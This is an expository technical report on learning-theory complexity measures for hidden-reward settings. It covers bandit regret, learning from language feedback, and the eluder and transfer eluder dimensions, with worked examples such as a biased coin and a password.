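# Complexity measures for learning from a verifier when the reward is hidden

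## Choosing actions when the reward is never shown

In machine learning theory, a complexity measure is a number that measures how hard a class of problems is to learn. When a learner repeatedly acts and gets a response, this number usually limits how many actions it may have to try before it can choose well. Most such measures assume that the learner sees a score after each action. Measures for hidden rewards cover problems where the learner is judged by a score it never sees and has to learn from some other response, such as a written comment. *Provably Learning from Language Feedback* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) proposed one of these measures, the transfer eluder dimension. A revised version appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 as *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*.

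### Repeated choice with a visible reward

The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which the learner still sees the reward. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) presents it as a basic framework for making decisions over time under uncertainty. The learner has a finite set of actions. In each of T rounds, it picks one and earns a reward between 0 and 1. Each action a has an average reward r∗(a), which the learner does not know in advance.

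Regret is the total reward that the learner loses over the T rounds compared with always playing the best action:

Regret(T) = Σₜ ( maxₐ r∗(a) − E[r∗(Aₜ)] ), with t running over the T rounds.

Here Aₜ is the action in round t, and E is the expectation. If the best action is worth 0.8 and the learner spends 100 rounds on one worth 0.5, its regret is 30. The aim is for regret to grow more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the learner keeps losing about the same amount per round. For K actions with no further structure, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives √(KT) as the optimal rate.

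This is hard because the learner sees the reward only of the action it picked. Suppose a good action gives reward 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, while a worse one gives 1 with probability 0.5 and otherwise 0. A greedy learner tries each once and from then on plays whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, it gets a 0 from the good action and a 1 from the worse one. The worse action's average then stays above 0, so the learner never returns to the good action and loses 0.3 on average in every later round. Expected regret therefore grows by at least 0.03 per round, without end. To avoid this, the learner has to divide its rounds between exploring (playing an action for what it may reveal) and exploiting (playing the action that looks best).

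Optimism is a standard way to settle that competition. As *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) describes it, the learner finds the most favourable environment that is still plausible given its data and plays the action that would be best there. If the action turns out as good as it would be in that environment, the learner has lost nothing by playing it. If it turns out worse, the result is evidence against that environment, and enough such evidence rules it out.

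All of this depends on the learner noticing that it was disappointed, which is exactly what a hidden reward prevents.

### Feedback in place of reward

In *LLF-Bench*, Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues (2023) deliberately hid the reward from the agent and called this setting learning from language feedback (LLF). Their benchmark has eight sets of tasks, ranging from poem writing to robot control. After each action, the software returns a comment in words and a numerical reward, but the reward is only for the experimenter to evaluate the agent, and the agent is not supposed to read it. The comments come in five types: they describe current performance, explain what was good about a past action, explain what was bad about one, suggest what to try next, or warn what to avoid. One of the task sets is a bandit problem in words, where the comment need not mention the reward and the experimenter computes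 regret from the hidden rewards.

The argument for learning from comments rather than numerical rewards is that a single number carries little information. A poet given a reward of 0.3 for a poem has to guess which line was wrong, while a comment can identify the line. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, is the special case where the teacher reports only the reward.

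The reward is more hidden in some tasks than in others. Cheng and colleagues point out that with detailed enough instructions, a language model can often tell from its own observations whether it has succeeded. For example, an agent that knows it must write a haiku can count syllables, give itself a reward of 0 or 1, and ignore the feedback, though it will probably learn slowly that way. In the mathematical version of the problem, the learner can find out about its rewards during play only through the feedback.

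### Hypotheses and the verifier

Xu and colleagues wrote down that mathematical version. In round t, the learner plays an action Aₜ and receives text feedback Oₜ, which the environment draws from a distribution f∗(Aₜ). The reward r∗(Aₜ) counts towards regret, but the learner never sees it. Xu and colleagues leave out the written instructions that open each LLF-Bench task because they assume the learner can already interpret the feedback.

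A hypothesis, written η, is a candidate description of the problem that determines both a reward r_η(a) and a feedback distribution f_η(a) for every action a. For a film recommender, a hypothesis could describe one user's tastes; for a video game, it could be the rules plus a guess at the hidden state. The learner starts with a set H of hypotheses, which may be enormous, and one of them, η∗, is true.

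The learner knows the reward mapping η → r_η but not the feedback mapping η → f_η. Given any description η of a user's tastes, for example, it can work out how much that user would like each film. The reward is still hidden because the learner doesn't know which description is true. Bandit theory has long made the same kind of assumption, treating the reward as a known function of some features with unknown weights. Leaving the feedback mapping unknown seems reasonable, because predicting a critic's exact words is much harder than recognising whether a comment fits.

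Given an action a, feedback o and a hypothesis η, the verifier returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, which is 0 when the hypothesis is consistent with the feedback and positive otherwise. Xu and colleagues give the example of a learner that summarises a story and is told that the summary misses the main character's motivation. Each hypothesis here is a marking scheme. A scheme that requires the character's motivation gets loss 0, and one that has no such requirement gets a positive loss. The learner can then apply optimism almost unchanged. It discards hypotheses whose cumulative loss grows too large, and plays the action with the highest reward that any remaining hypothesis allows.

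The verifier in LLF uses the teacher's feedback to assign a loss to each hypothesis about the problem, and doesn't judge the action itself. If the learner answers "12" and the teacher replies "wrong", the hypothesis "the answer is 15" has loss 0 and the hypothesis "the answer is 12" has a positive loss. This helps the learner rule out 12, but the learner still doesn't know whether 15 is right. In machine learning, "verifier" usually means something else. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), for example, a verifier is a model trained to judge whether a proposed solution is correct, and the system generates 100 solutions per problem and uses the verifier to search among them. A learner with a reliable verifier of that kind could score every action directly, so the reward would no longer be hidden.

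### Three assumptions

The theory rests on three assumptions, and each excludes a different kind of trouble.

A learner that knows the reward mapping can tell which actions are best under the true description once it finds that description. Small errors in the mapping are tolerable. Xu and colleagues show that if the learner's version is off by at most δ, their regret bound grows by order δT.

Access to a verifier rules out feedback that the learner can't read, such as comments in a language it doesn't know. But the verifier may still give two hypotheses the same loss on every action and every comment, and then the learner can't tell them apart.

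The remaining assumption, unbiased feedback, concerns averages. Write E_η[ℓ(a, O, η′)] for the expected verifier loss of a hypothesis η′ on action a when η generates the feedback O. Feedback is unbiased if, for every action a and every pair η, η′ in H,

E_η[ℓ(a, O, η)] ≤ E_η[ℓ(a, O, η′)].

The assumption is that the hypothesis that generates the feedback has the lowest expected loss on it. This allows for a teacher who is sometimes careless and a verifier that sometimes misreads the feedback, but not for systematic errors, such as when a teacher is habitually sarcastic and the verifier takes every "great job" literally.

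Even the true hypothesis can have a positive loss when feedback is noisy, so excess verifier loss is a better guide than raw loss. A hypothesis's excess verifier loss is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis achieves on the same feedback. Under unbiased feedback, the true hypothesis always has excess 0, but other hypotheses may too, because the inequality above allows ties.

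### A coin with three possible biases

A small example, worked out for this report, quantifies these losses. A coin lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5 under three hypotheses. In each round, the learner calls heads or tails and hears only "match" or "miss". The reward of a call is its probability of being right, so calling heads is worth 0, 0.1 or 0.5 under the three hypotheses, and calling tails is worth 1, 0.9 or 0.5.

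The strictest reading of "consistent" gives a verifier that objects only to the impossible: its loss is 1 if the feedback could not have occurred under the hypothesis, and 0 otherwise. A milder one scores "match" as 1 and "miss" as 0, and takes the squared distance between that score and the hypothesis's predicted reward. (By this standard a merely possible outcome can still carry a loss, so it bends the rule that consistent means 0, but Xu and colleagues use squared losses of this form themselves.) When the learner calls heads, the losses are:

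| Hypothesis (probability of heads) | Strict loss, "match" | Strict loss, "miss" | Squared loss, "match" | Squared loss, "miss" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Suppose the truth is 0.1. After a single "match", the true hypothesis has a squared loss of 0.81, while the hypothesis 0.5 has a loss of only 0.25. But the true hypothesis has the lowest expected loss, 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, compared with 0.10 for the hypothesis 0 and 0.25 for the hypothesis 0.5. Their excess losses over the truth are therefore 0.01 and 0.16, which are exactly the squared differences in predicted reward.

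Under the strict loss, the hypothesis 0 has excess 0.1 and the fair coin has excess 0. A single "match" rules out the hypothesis 0, though there is about a 10% chance that none has appeared after 22 rounds. No feedback ever counts against the fair coin. A person who saw 100 heads in 1,000 tosses would reject the fair coin, but the strict verifier can't, because it checks each toss separately and a fair coin could have produced any of them. The information a learner gets therefore depends on both the feedback and the verifier, and a coarse verifier can discard evidence that the feedback contains.

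In this problem the bluntness happens to be harmless. Tails is the best call when the probability of heads is 0 or 0.1, and as good as heads when it is 0.5, so a learner that always calls tails has no regret with any of these coins.

### When no learner can succeed

The bluntness causes failure in the following simple problem. There are two actions, a and b, and two hypotheses. Under the first hypothesis, a has reward 1 and b has reward 0; under the second, the rewards are swapped. After each action, the environment prints random text from a distribution that is the same for both actions and under both hypotheses.

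Any learner's action in a round can depend only on its past actions, the past feedback and its own random choices. Since the feedback text has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so does the learner's history. Let N be the expected number of times the learner plays a in T rounds, which is therefore the same under both hypotheses. The expected regret is T − N if a is the good action and N if b is. These sum to T, so under at least one hypothesis the learner's expected regret is at least T/2, the expected regret of choosing by coin toss.

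Nothing in this example violates the three assumptions. The learner knows what each hypothesis would pay, and a verifier that always returns 0 makes the feedback unbiased. A cleverer verifier wouldn't help. Both hypotheses generate the same text, so unbiasedness requires each to have the lowest expected loss on it, and each therefore has excess 0 when the other is true. The assumptions make feedback readable and honest, but they don't make it relevant. (Partial monitoring, an older theory of indirect feedback, has a name for problems in which no information can identify the best action: *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) and *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) both list them as "hopeless", with regret proportional to T.)

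Perfectly orderly feedback can fail in the same way as random text. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that never sees its reward and has to discover what the feedback means, such as a prosthetic arm that reads its user's signals. Suppose one action always produces signal x, the other always produces signal y, and the learner doesn't know which signal means pleasure. "The first action is good and x means pleasure" predicts the same signals as "the second action is good and y means pleasure". The argument above therefore applies unchanged, and the learner again loses T/2.

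Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the feedback depends on the action only through the reward, and that random actions do badly. If one of ten actions is good, a random choice succeeds a tenth of the time, so the rare signal must be the one that means success. The second assumption fails when there are only two actions and one is good, because a random choice then succeeds half the time and neither signal is rare.

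LLF doesn't assume such a link at the outset. Feedback may be a disguised reward, a hint about some other action, or noise, and how hard the problem is depends on which. Under the squared loss, the coin-guesser learns as much about tails by calling heads as by calling tails. If the feedback is random text, a thousand rounds on one action leave the reward of the other as uncertain as before. A complexity measure for hidden rewards has to quantify how much feedback on some actions reveals about the reward of another, including in cases between these two extremes.

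## The eluder dimension, for learners who see the reward

The eluder dimension is a standard measure of how much some actions reveal about others when the learner sees the reward. Russo and Van Roy (2013) introduced it in *Eluder Dimension and the Sample Complexity of Optimistic Exploration*, using the example of a politician who wants to hide her position from reporters. She has to keep talking, and each statement must be new, meaning that it doesn't clearly follow from what she said before. The eluder dimension is roughly the number of statements she can make before the reporters know her position.

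In a bandit problem, the learner sees the reward of each action it tries. If the rewards of different actions are closely linked, it soon runs out of actions whose rewards it can't predict. It may have to try every action if the rewards are unrelated.

### Dependence between actions

When the reward is visible, a hypothesis consists only of a reward function f, which assigns an average reward f(a) between 0 and 1 to each action a. Let F be the set of reward functions that the learner considers possible, including the true one, r∗.

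Fix a number ε > 0, the size of error that the learner is willing to ignore. Russo and Van Roy call an action a *ε-dependent* on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of functions f, g in F with

√( Σᵢ (f(aᵢ) − g(aᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfies f(a) − g(a) ≤ ε. In other words, any two functions that nearly agree on the earlier actions, taken together, also nearly agree on a. If some pair nearly agrees on the earlier actions but differs by more than ε on a, then a is *ε-independent* of them.

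The ε-eluder dimension, dim(F, ε), is the length of the longest sequence of actions such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-independent of the ones before it. The actions can come in the worst order for the learner, and each step can use a different pair of functions to establish independence. The definition is modeled on the dimension of a vector space, which is the length of the longest sequence of vectors in which none is a linear combination of the earlier ones.

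The words "for some ε′ ≥ ε" look like a technicality, but without them the count can behave oddly. Here is a small case, worked out for this report, with two actions and three possible reward functions:

| Reward function | Reward of a | Reward of b |
|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| f₂ | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| f₃ | 0.9 | 0.3 |

At scale 0.1, the longest sequence has length 1, because any two of the functions differ by at least 0.3 on either action. At scale 0.5, the sequence a, b qualifies. Action a can come first because f₁ and f₃ differ by 0.9 on it. Action b can follow because f₁ and f₂ differ by 0.9 on b but only 0.3 on a, which counts as agreement at this scale. The sequence is longer at the coarser scale, so a learner that needs less precision would seem to face a harder problem.

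Taking the largest count over all ε′ ≥ ε fixes this. The dimension is then 2 at both scales, and it never rises as ε grows. Russo and Van Roy need that property when rewards are noisy, because their proof adds up errors of every size above 1/T and bounds them using the dimension at 1/T. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh (2026) leave out the ε′ ≥ ε clause when they restate the definition in *The Tilted Sampling Problem*.

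### Separate actions, linear rewards and a password

With K actions, the dimension is at most K, whatever F contains, because an independent sequence never repeats an action. If a has already appeared, two functions whose total discrepancy on the past is at most ε can differ by at most ε on a, so a depends on the actions before it. Osband and Van Roy (2014) point out in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* that the bound is tight when the actions are unrelated. If F contains every possible assignment of rewards between 0 and 1, then for each new action, some pair of functions agrees on all earlier actions and differs on the new one.

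A small F also limits the dimension. Once a pair of functions in F has differed by more than ε on an action in the sequence, it no longer counts as agreeing on past actions, so each pair can justify adding only one action. The sequence's length is therefore at most the number of pairs, as Li, Foster and colleagues (2021) note in *Understanding the Eluder Dimension*.

Linear rewards are the case where the dimension is most useful, because it doesn't depend on the number of actions at all. Each action has d known features, and its reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Suppose the feature vectors have length at most 1 and the weight vectors length at most S. The bound that Russo and Van Roy (2013), in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling*, prove then reads

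dim(F, ε) ≤ 3d · e/(e − 1) · ln(3 + 3(2S/ε)²) + 1,

which is of order d log(1/ε). Their proof follows a matrix that accumulates the features of the actions so far. Each new independent action multiplies its determinant by at least 3/2, so the determinant grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. But features of bounded length only let it grow like a power of that length, so the sequence has to stop.

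The logarithm may look like slack in the proof, since d exact measurements in different directions would determine all the weights. It's real, though, and one dimension is enough to show it. Let the reward be θa, with an unknown weight θ and an action a that both lie between 0 and 1. At scale 0.1, the following eight actions form an independent sequence:

0.11, 0.12, 0.17, 0.24, 0.34, 0.48, 0.68, 0.96.

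For example, the weights 0 and 0.9 differ in reward by 0.099 on the first action, which counts as agreement, and by 0.108 on the second, which doesn't. In general, each action must be larger than the square root of the sum of the earlier squares, so this sum more than doubles every time. It starts above 0.01 and would exceed 1.28 after eight actions, which leaves no room for a ninth. The dimension at scale 0.1 is therefore exactly 8, although there is only one unknown number. (The general formula, with S = 1, allows up to 34.)

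A password is the other extreme. The actions are the 2^L strings of L bits, and each possible reward function gives reward 1 to one string, the password, and 0 to the rest. Two of these functions differ only on their two passwords, so at any scale below 1, a new string is independent of the earlier ones as long as at least one other string hasn't appeared yet. The sequence can therefore continue until one string remains, and the dimension is 2^L − 1, which is 1,023 for 10 bits and 1,048,575 for 20.

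Russo and Van Roy use the same example with n actions and give the dimension as n, but a direct count from their definition gives n − 1, because a learner that has seen all the other strings fail already knows that the last one works. The dimension would be n if F also included a function for the case where no string works.

The password example also shows why measures from ordinary prediction don't carry over. The best known is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions produce every pattern of 0s and 1s. It is only 1 here, because no function gives reward 1 to two strings. Predicting the reward of a random string is easy, since "0" is almost always right, but that doesn't help anyone find the password.

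### The regret bound without noise

Suppose that playing an action shows its reward exactly. Before round t, the version space Fₜ is the set of functions in F that match every reward seen so far. It always contains r∗. The width at an action a is the largest gap between the true reward and any prediction in the version space:

wₜ(a) = max |f(a) − r∗(a)|, over all f in Fₜ.

Russo and Van Roy measure width between any two functions in the set, which can be larger, but the gap to r∗ is enough here. The learner can't compute this width because it doesn't know r∗, but it doesn't need to. It plays optimistically, choosing an action Aₜ and a function fₜ from the version space Fₜ to maximize fₜ(Aₜ). For simplicity, we assume these maxima exist.

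The regret in a round is at most the width. Let a∗ be the best action. Since r∗ is in the version space, the optimistic value fₜ(Aₜ) is at least r∗(a∗). Therefore

r∗(a∗) − r∗(Aₜ) ≤ fₜ(Aₜ) − r∗(Aₜ) ≤ wₜ(Aₜ).

Suppose the width at Aₜ is above ε. Then some f in the version space differs from r∗ by more than ε on Aₜ. Both functions match all the rewards seen so far, so their discrepancy on the earlier actions is 0. Therefore Aₜ is ε-independent of those actions.

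List, in order, the actions from all rounds in which the width was above ε. Each is ε-independent of the earlier actions on the list, because two functions that agree on the whole past also agree on any part of it. The list is thus one of the sequences that the eluder dimension counts, and it has at most dim(F, ε) entries. Each of those rounds costs at most 1, and every other round costs at most ε. Adding them up gives

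Regret(T) ≤ dim(F, ε) + εT.

With ε = 1/T, regret is at most dim(F, 1/T) + 1. For the password, ε can shrink towards 0 without changing the dimension, so the bound becomes 2^L − 1. A learner that finds the password last has exactly this regret.

For linear rewards, the bound is of order d log T, which is larger than necessary. If functions agree exactly on some actions, they also agree on every action whose features are a linear combination of those actions' features. The width can therefore be positive in at most d rounds, and regret is at most d. The logarithm comes from counting near agreement as agreement, which a learner with exact rewards never has to do.

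Every pair of functions in the proof includes r∗, so the proof also works with a smaller count that fixes one member of each pair at r∗. Li and colleagues define the eluder dimension this way.

### Noisy rewards

With noise, one observation no longer settles the reward of an action, and the true function may fail to match the data exactly. Russo and Van Roy therefore keep every function whose predictions on past actions are close to those of the best-fitting one, within a total squared distance β. The learner may now have to return to the same uncertain action several times. They show that the width exceeds ε in at most (4β/ε² + 1) · dim(F, ε) rounds. For a finite F, this leads to regret of order

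√( dim(F, 1/T) × log(|F| T) × T ),

plus a term proportional to the dimension. The same rate holds, on average over the learner's prior beliefs, for Thompson sampling, which plays each action with the probability that it is the best one. If F is infinite, the number of functions needed to approximate all of F takes the place of |F|.

Of the two factors under the root, the dimension limits how long uncertainty can persist from action to action, and the logarithm accounts for the risk that a wrong function fits the noise by chance. For linear rewards, the bound is of order d√T log T, which is optimal up to the factor log T. For K unrelated actions, the logarithm is of order K, so the bound is about K√T, which is √K times the optimal √(KT).

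Osband and Van Roy extended the definition to vector-valued functions. This made it usable in reinforcement learning, where the learner also has to predict which state will follow its action.

A recent variant adds up squared widths. Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh study a learner that should choose good actions more often than bad ones without settling on a single best action, as a system might when it generates varied outputs. Its regret depends on squared widths, which shrink faster than the widths themselves. In place of a longest sequence, they use the smallest number d for which

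Σₜ (fₜ(aₜ) − gₜ(aₜ))² / ( ε + Σₛ (fₜ(aₛ) − gₜ(aₛ))² ) ≤ d, with s running over the rounds before t,

holds for every sequence of T actions and every choice of function pairs. They call it the squared eluder coefficient. A term is large when a pair agreed on the past and disagrees now, so the coefficient measures the same thing as the dimension. For linear rewards, it gives regret that grows only logarithmically in T, provided that the learner's preference for good actions has a fixed strength.

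### Where the dimension is too large

A small eluder dimension guarantees low regret, but a problem with a large one can still be easy. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that optimism can have exponentially more regret than the optimal rate. This can happen in a variant of the password problem with L extra actions, where the k-th gives reward 0.1 if the k-th bit of the password is 1, and 0 otherwise. A sensible learner plays these first and knows the password after L rounds. An optimist ignores them, because an untried string might give reward 1 and the extra actions never give more than 0.1. With 20 bits, the sensible learner has regret at most 20, and the optimist may have regret of more than a million.

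The dimension doesn't register the hints either. Adding actions can never shorten the longest independent sequence, however informative the new actions are.

The eluder dimension can also be large for a class that people use in practice. In a generalised linear model, the reward is an increasing function of a weighted sum of features. Russo and Van Roy bound the dimension of such a class by roughly r²d log(1/ε), where r is the ratio of the function's steepest slope to its flattest. This bound is not useful for a ReLU neuron, whose output is max(0, u) for a weighted sum u, because its slope is 0 whenever u is negative. Li and colleagues and, independently, Dong and colleagues prove that the dimension for ReLU neurons can be exponential in the number of weights.

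Here is one way to see it, again worked out for this report. Let the reward be max(0, ⟨w, x⟩), where ⟨w, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and the weights w and the action x are vectors of length 1 with d + 1 coordinates. In d dimensions, there are about e^(d/16) vectors vᵢ of length 1 such that ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ is at most 1/2 for any two of them (random choices of signs will do). Take the weights wᵢ = (vᵢ, 1)/√2 and the actions xⱼ = (2vⱼ, −1)/√5. Then

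⟨wᵢ, xⱼ⟩ = (2⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩ − 1)/√10,

which is about 0.32 if i = j, and zero or negative otherwise. Among these actions, each wᵢ therefore rewards only its own xᵢ. This is the password problem with a smaller prize, and the dimension at any scale below 0.32 is at least about e^(d/16) − 1.

Yet the class is easy to learn if the learner may play any vector of length 1. Playing a coordinate direction and then its opposite gives max(0, wₖ) and max(0, −wₖ), whose difference is wₖ. After 2(d + 1) noiseless rounds, the learner knows every weight, and the best action is w itself. For d = 160, this takes 322 rounds, while the eluder dimension is about 22,000. If the learner could play only the xⱼ, the large dimension would accurately reflect the difficulty of learning.

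Not every class with a small eluder dimension is effectively a generalised linear model. Li and colleagues found some that would need exponentially many features to be written in that form.

A nearly flat stretch causes problems even if the slope never reaches 0. Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, study this for costs between 0 and 1, where lower is better. If the best action's average cost c∗ is close to 0, its observed costs hardly vary, so a good learner should have lower regret. They aim for a regret bound whose leading term is about √(c∗ × complexity × T). In a logistic model, the average cost is 1/(1 + e^(−u)) for a weighted sum u between −S and S, so c∗ can be as small as about e^(−S).

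Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the ordinary eluder dimension of the excess losses in this model grows exponentially with S if the number of features grows too. Any bound with this dimension in its leading term therefore carries a factor exponential in S. They conclude that using it as the complexity completely cancels the benefit of a small c∗. The lower bound alone doesn't quite establish that, because in the logistic case its exponential factor is at most e^(S/40), which can't offset e^(−S).

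Their remedy is to cap the scale. The ordinary dimension takes the largest count over all ε′ ≥ ε, while their localised version takes it only over ε ≤ ε′ ≤ σ. Functions with large excess losses are soon eliminated from the version space, so the leading term only has to account for functions close to the truth. For generalised linear models with a small enough σ, the localised dimension is again of order d log(1/ε). The flat stretch still contributes a factor of e^S for the logistic learner, but in a term that grows only logarithmically with T.

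## The transfer eluder dimension

When the reward is hidden, the learner can check a hypothesis only against past feedback. Xu and colleagues therefore modified the eluder dimension to measure agreement on past actions by verifier loss, while still measuring disagreement on the next action by reward. The resulting transfer eluder dimension is roughly the number of actions a learner can try, each with a reward that the earlier feedback left uncertain.

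### The definition

Let m_η(a) be the lowest expected loss that any hypothesis in H achieves on action a when η generates the feedback. The excess verifier loss of η′ is E_η[ℓ(a, O, η′)] − m_η(a).

An action a is *ε-transfer dependent* on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ if every pair of hypotheses η, η′ in H with

Σᵢ ( E_η[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η′)] − m_η(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε.

Suppose that η is true and the learner has played a₁, …, aₙ. For a to depend on these actions, every η′ that fits the resulting feedback almost as well as any hypothesis could must also predict nearly the right reward for a. If some pair η, η′ violates this condition, a is *ε-transfer independent* of the earlier actions.

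The ε-transfer eluder dimension, dim_TE(H, ℓ, ε), is the length of the longest sequence of actions such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each action is ε′-transfer independent of the ones before it. An action that appears twice in the sequence adds two terms to the sum in the definition of transfer independence. If such sequences can be arbitrarily long, the dimension is infinite.

Only one row differs in substance from the definition for visible rewards:

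| | Eluder dimension | Transfer eluder dimension |
|---|---|---|
| What the pair consists of | two reward functions | two hypotheses, each with a reward function and a feedback distribution |
| Discrepancy on a past action | squared difference in reward | excess verifier loss |
| Limit on the total past discrepancy | ε² | ε² |
| Discrepancy on the new action | difference in reward | difference in reward |

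The last row is the same because the learner is trying to earn reward. Xu and colleagues describe the goal as "accurate reward prediction, not feedback recovery". If two hypotheses about a film critic differ completely on her vocabulary but match on how much she likes each film, that pair never makes an action independent, and the learner doesn't need to find out which is right.

### Why excess loss, and whose feedback

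Raw verifier loss would count noise as evidence. In the coin example, suppose the true probability of heads is 0.1 and the loss is squared. The true hypothesis then has an expected loss of 0.09 per round, so its expected total after three rounds is 0.27, which exceeds the limit of 0.25 at scale 0.5. Every other hypothesis has a larger expected total, so no hypothesis would meet the first condition with this coin as the truth, and the feedback would seem to have settled questions that were still open.

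An extreme case is a verifier that returns 1 whatever the feedback and the hypothesis. It teaches the learner nothing. But with raw losses, a single past action would put every pair over the limit at any scale below 1, so every later action would count as dependent and the dimension would be 1. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss gives every hypothesis an excess of 0, and the dimension becomes infinite, as it should. (This assumes that the hypotheses disagree about the reward of at least one action.)

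In the definition, η generates the feedback and η′ is evaluated by its loss on that feedback. This matches the learner's position, since the environment generates feedback from η∗ and the learner keeps or discards each other hypothesis according to its loss on that feedback. In their regret proof, Xu and colleagues apply the definition with η∗ as η and a hypothesis the learner has not discarded as η′. The definition allows any hypothesis to be η because any of them might be the true one.

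The excess can differ greatly depending on which of the two hypotheses is true. Suppose a learner calls heads and the strict verifier rejects only feedback that could not have occurred. If the coin is fair, half of the calls produce a "match", which is impossible for a coin that never lands heads, so that hypothesis has an excess of 0.5 per call. If the coin never lands heads, the learner receives only "miss", which is possible with a fair coin, so the fair-coin hypothesis always has an excess of 0. A pair of hypotheses can therefore show that an action is independent even if the feedback would separate them were the other hypothesis true. Russo and Van Roy similarly wanted a notion of dependence for visible rewards that guarantees useful information, whereas the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension only requires that an observation might be useful.

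The learner can only use differences between the two feedback distributions that show up in the verifier's losses, because it doesn't know the feedback mapping and so can't compare the distributions directly.

### Why ε² for the past and ε for the reward

The ε is squared because Russo and Van Roy's original definition limits the square root of the summed squares to ε, which limits the sum to ε².

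Excess loss fits into this sum without any conversion when the verifier uses a squared loss. Suppose the feedback is a noisy score G with average r_η(a), and the verifier returns the squared distance between G and the reward that a hypothesis predicts. When η is true, the expected loss of η′ is

Var(G) + (r_η(a) − r_η′(a))².

The expected loss of η is the variance of G, so the excess loss of η′ is the squared difference in reward. With this feedback and verifier, the transfer eluder dimension therefore equals the ordinary eluder dimension.

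A limit of ε on the past sum, instead of ε², would break this link. Suppose there is one action, the learner sees its reward without noise, and two hypotheses differ on that reward by just over 0.01. Each play adds just over 0.0001 to the sum. At scale ε = 0.01, a limit of ε would let the action appear about 100 times in an independent sequence, although one observation reveals its reward. With the limit of ε² = 0.0001, it appears once.

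### Two actions and an infinite dimension

When the reward is visible, an independent sequence never repeats an action. Under transfer dependence it can, because the feedback on an action may give no information about that action's own reward, and playing the action again then leaves its reward as uncertain as before.

The following case, worked out for this report, has two actions and two hypotheses:

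| Hypothesis | Reward of a | Reward of b | Feedback on a | Feedback on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η₁ | 1 | 0.5 | "thanks" | "a is good" |
| η₂ | 0 | 0.5 | "thanks" | "a is bad" |

The verifier returns 1 if the feedback contradicts the hypothesis and 0 otherwise. Since "thanks" contradicts neither hypothesis, playing a adds nothing to the sum, however often the learner does it. But the two hypotheses differ by 1 on the reward of a, so at any scale below 1, a is transfer independent of any number of earlier plays of a, and the transfer eluder dimension is infinite. If the reward were visible, one play of a would distinguish the two hypotheses, and the eluder dimension would be 1.

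The number of actions and the number of pairs both bound the ordinary eluder dimension, but neither bounds the transfer eluder dimension here, because the disagreement about reward never affects the verifier's output.

An optimistic learner plays a in every round of this problem. It chooses a first because η₁ allows a reward of 1 there, while b is worth only 0.5. The reply, "thanks", rules out neither hypothesis, so the learner chooses a again. If η₂ is true, its regret grows by 0.5 every round. A learner that played b once would find out which hypothesis is true and have a total regret of at most 0.5.

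Now suppose that b also produces only "thanks". The problem is then as hopeless as the one with random text, since any learner has regret of at least T/4 under at least one hypothesis. The transfer eluder dimension is still infinite, so it does not distinguish a problem that a single informative action would solve from one that nothing would solve.

### A password with feedback on every bit

Xu and colleagues use the password problem to show that feedback can help a great deal. The problem's dimension is 2^L − 1 when the reward is the only feedback. In their example, the reward still comes only for the complete password, but the environment also tells the learner which bits of its string are correct.

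Each hypothesis corresponds to a possible password. To score a hypothesis, the verifier computes which bits of the action would be correct if that password were the true one, and returns the fraction of bits on which the result differs from the feedback.

Suppose two passwords differ in k places. At each of those places, exactly one password matches the action's bit, so the two imply opposite feedback, while they imply the same feedback everywhere else. If one password is true, the other therefore has an excess loss of k/L, whichever action the learner played.

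Any two different passwords differ in at least one place, so a single action gives the wrong one an excess of at least 1/L. If ε² is below 1/L, no two different hypotheses stay within the limit after one action, so every later action is dependent. The first action is always independent because nothing comes before it, so the longest sequence at this scale has length 1. Xu and colleagues state this result for ε below 1/L, which is a little stricter than necessary.

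Here is one run with L = 4 and the password 1011. All 16 strings look equally promising to an optimist at the start, so suppose it plays 0000. The feedback is "wrong, right, wrong, wrong". The verifier's losses are then:

| Places where a candidate differs from 1011 | Number of candidates | Verifier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

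For example, if 1010 were the password, the feedback on 0000 would be "wrong, right, wrong, right". That differs from the actual feedback in one place out of four, so the loss of 1010 is 0.25. Since the feedback is exact, the learner can discard all 15 candidates with a positive loss. In round 2 it plays 1011 and has no further regret.

The learner's total regret is 1. This agrees with the counting argument for noiseless, visible rewards, which also applies to exact feedback when verifier losses replace rewards. A learner told only whether the whole string was right would have regret of up to 15, and 7.5 on average if every password is equally likely.

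The dimension as defined is L rather than 1, because the definition takes the longest sequence at any scale ε′ ≥ ε, and at coarser scales a one-bit error counts as near agreement. With L = 4 and ε′ = 0.9, the distance accumulated over past actions can be at most 0.81. Two passwords that differ in one bit are only 0.75 apart after three actions, while their rewards differ by 1 on either password, so a fourth action can still be independent. After four actions their distance is 1, which exceeds the limit at every scale below 1, so a fifth action cannot be independent. The dimension is therefore 4, and the same count gives L in general.

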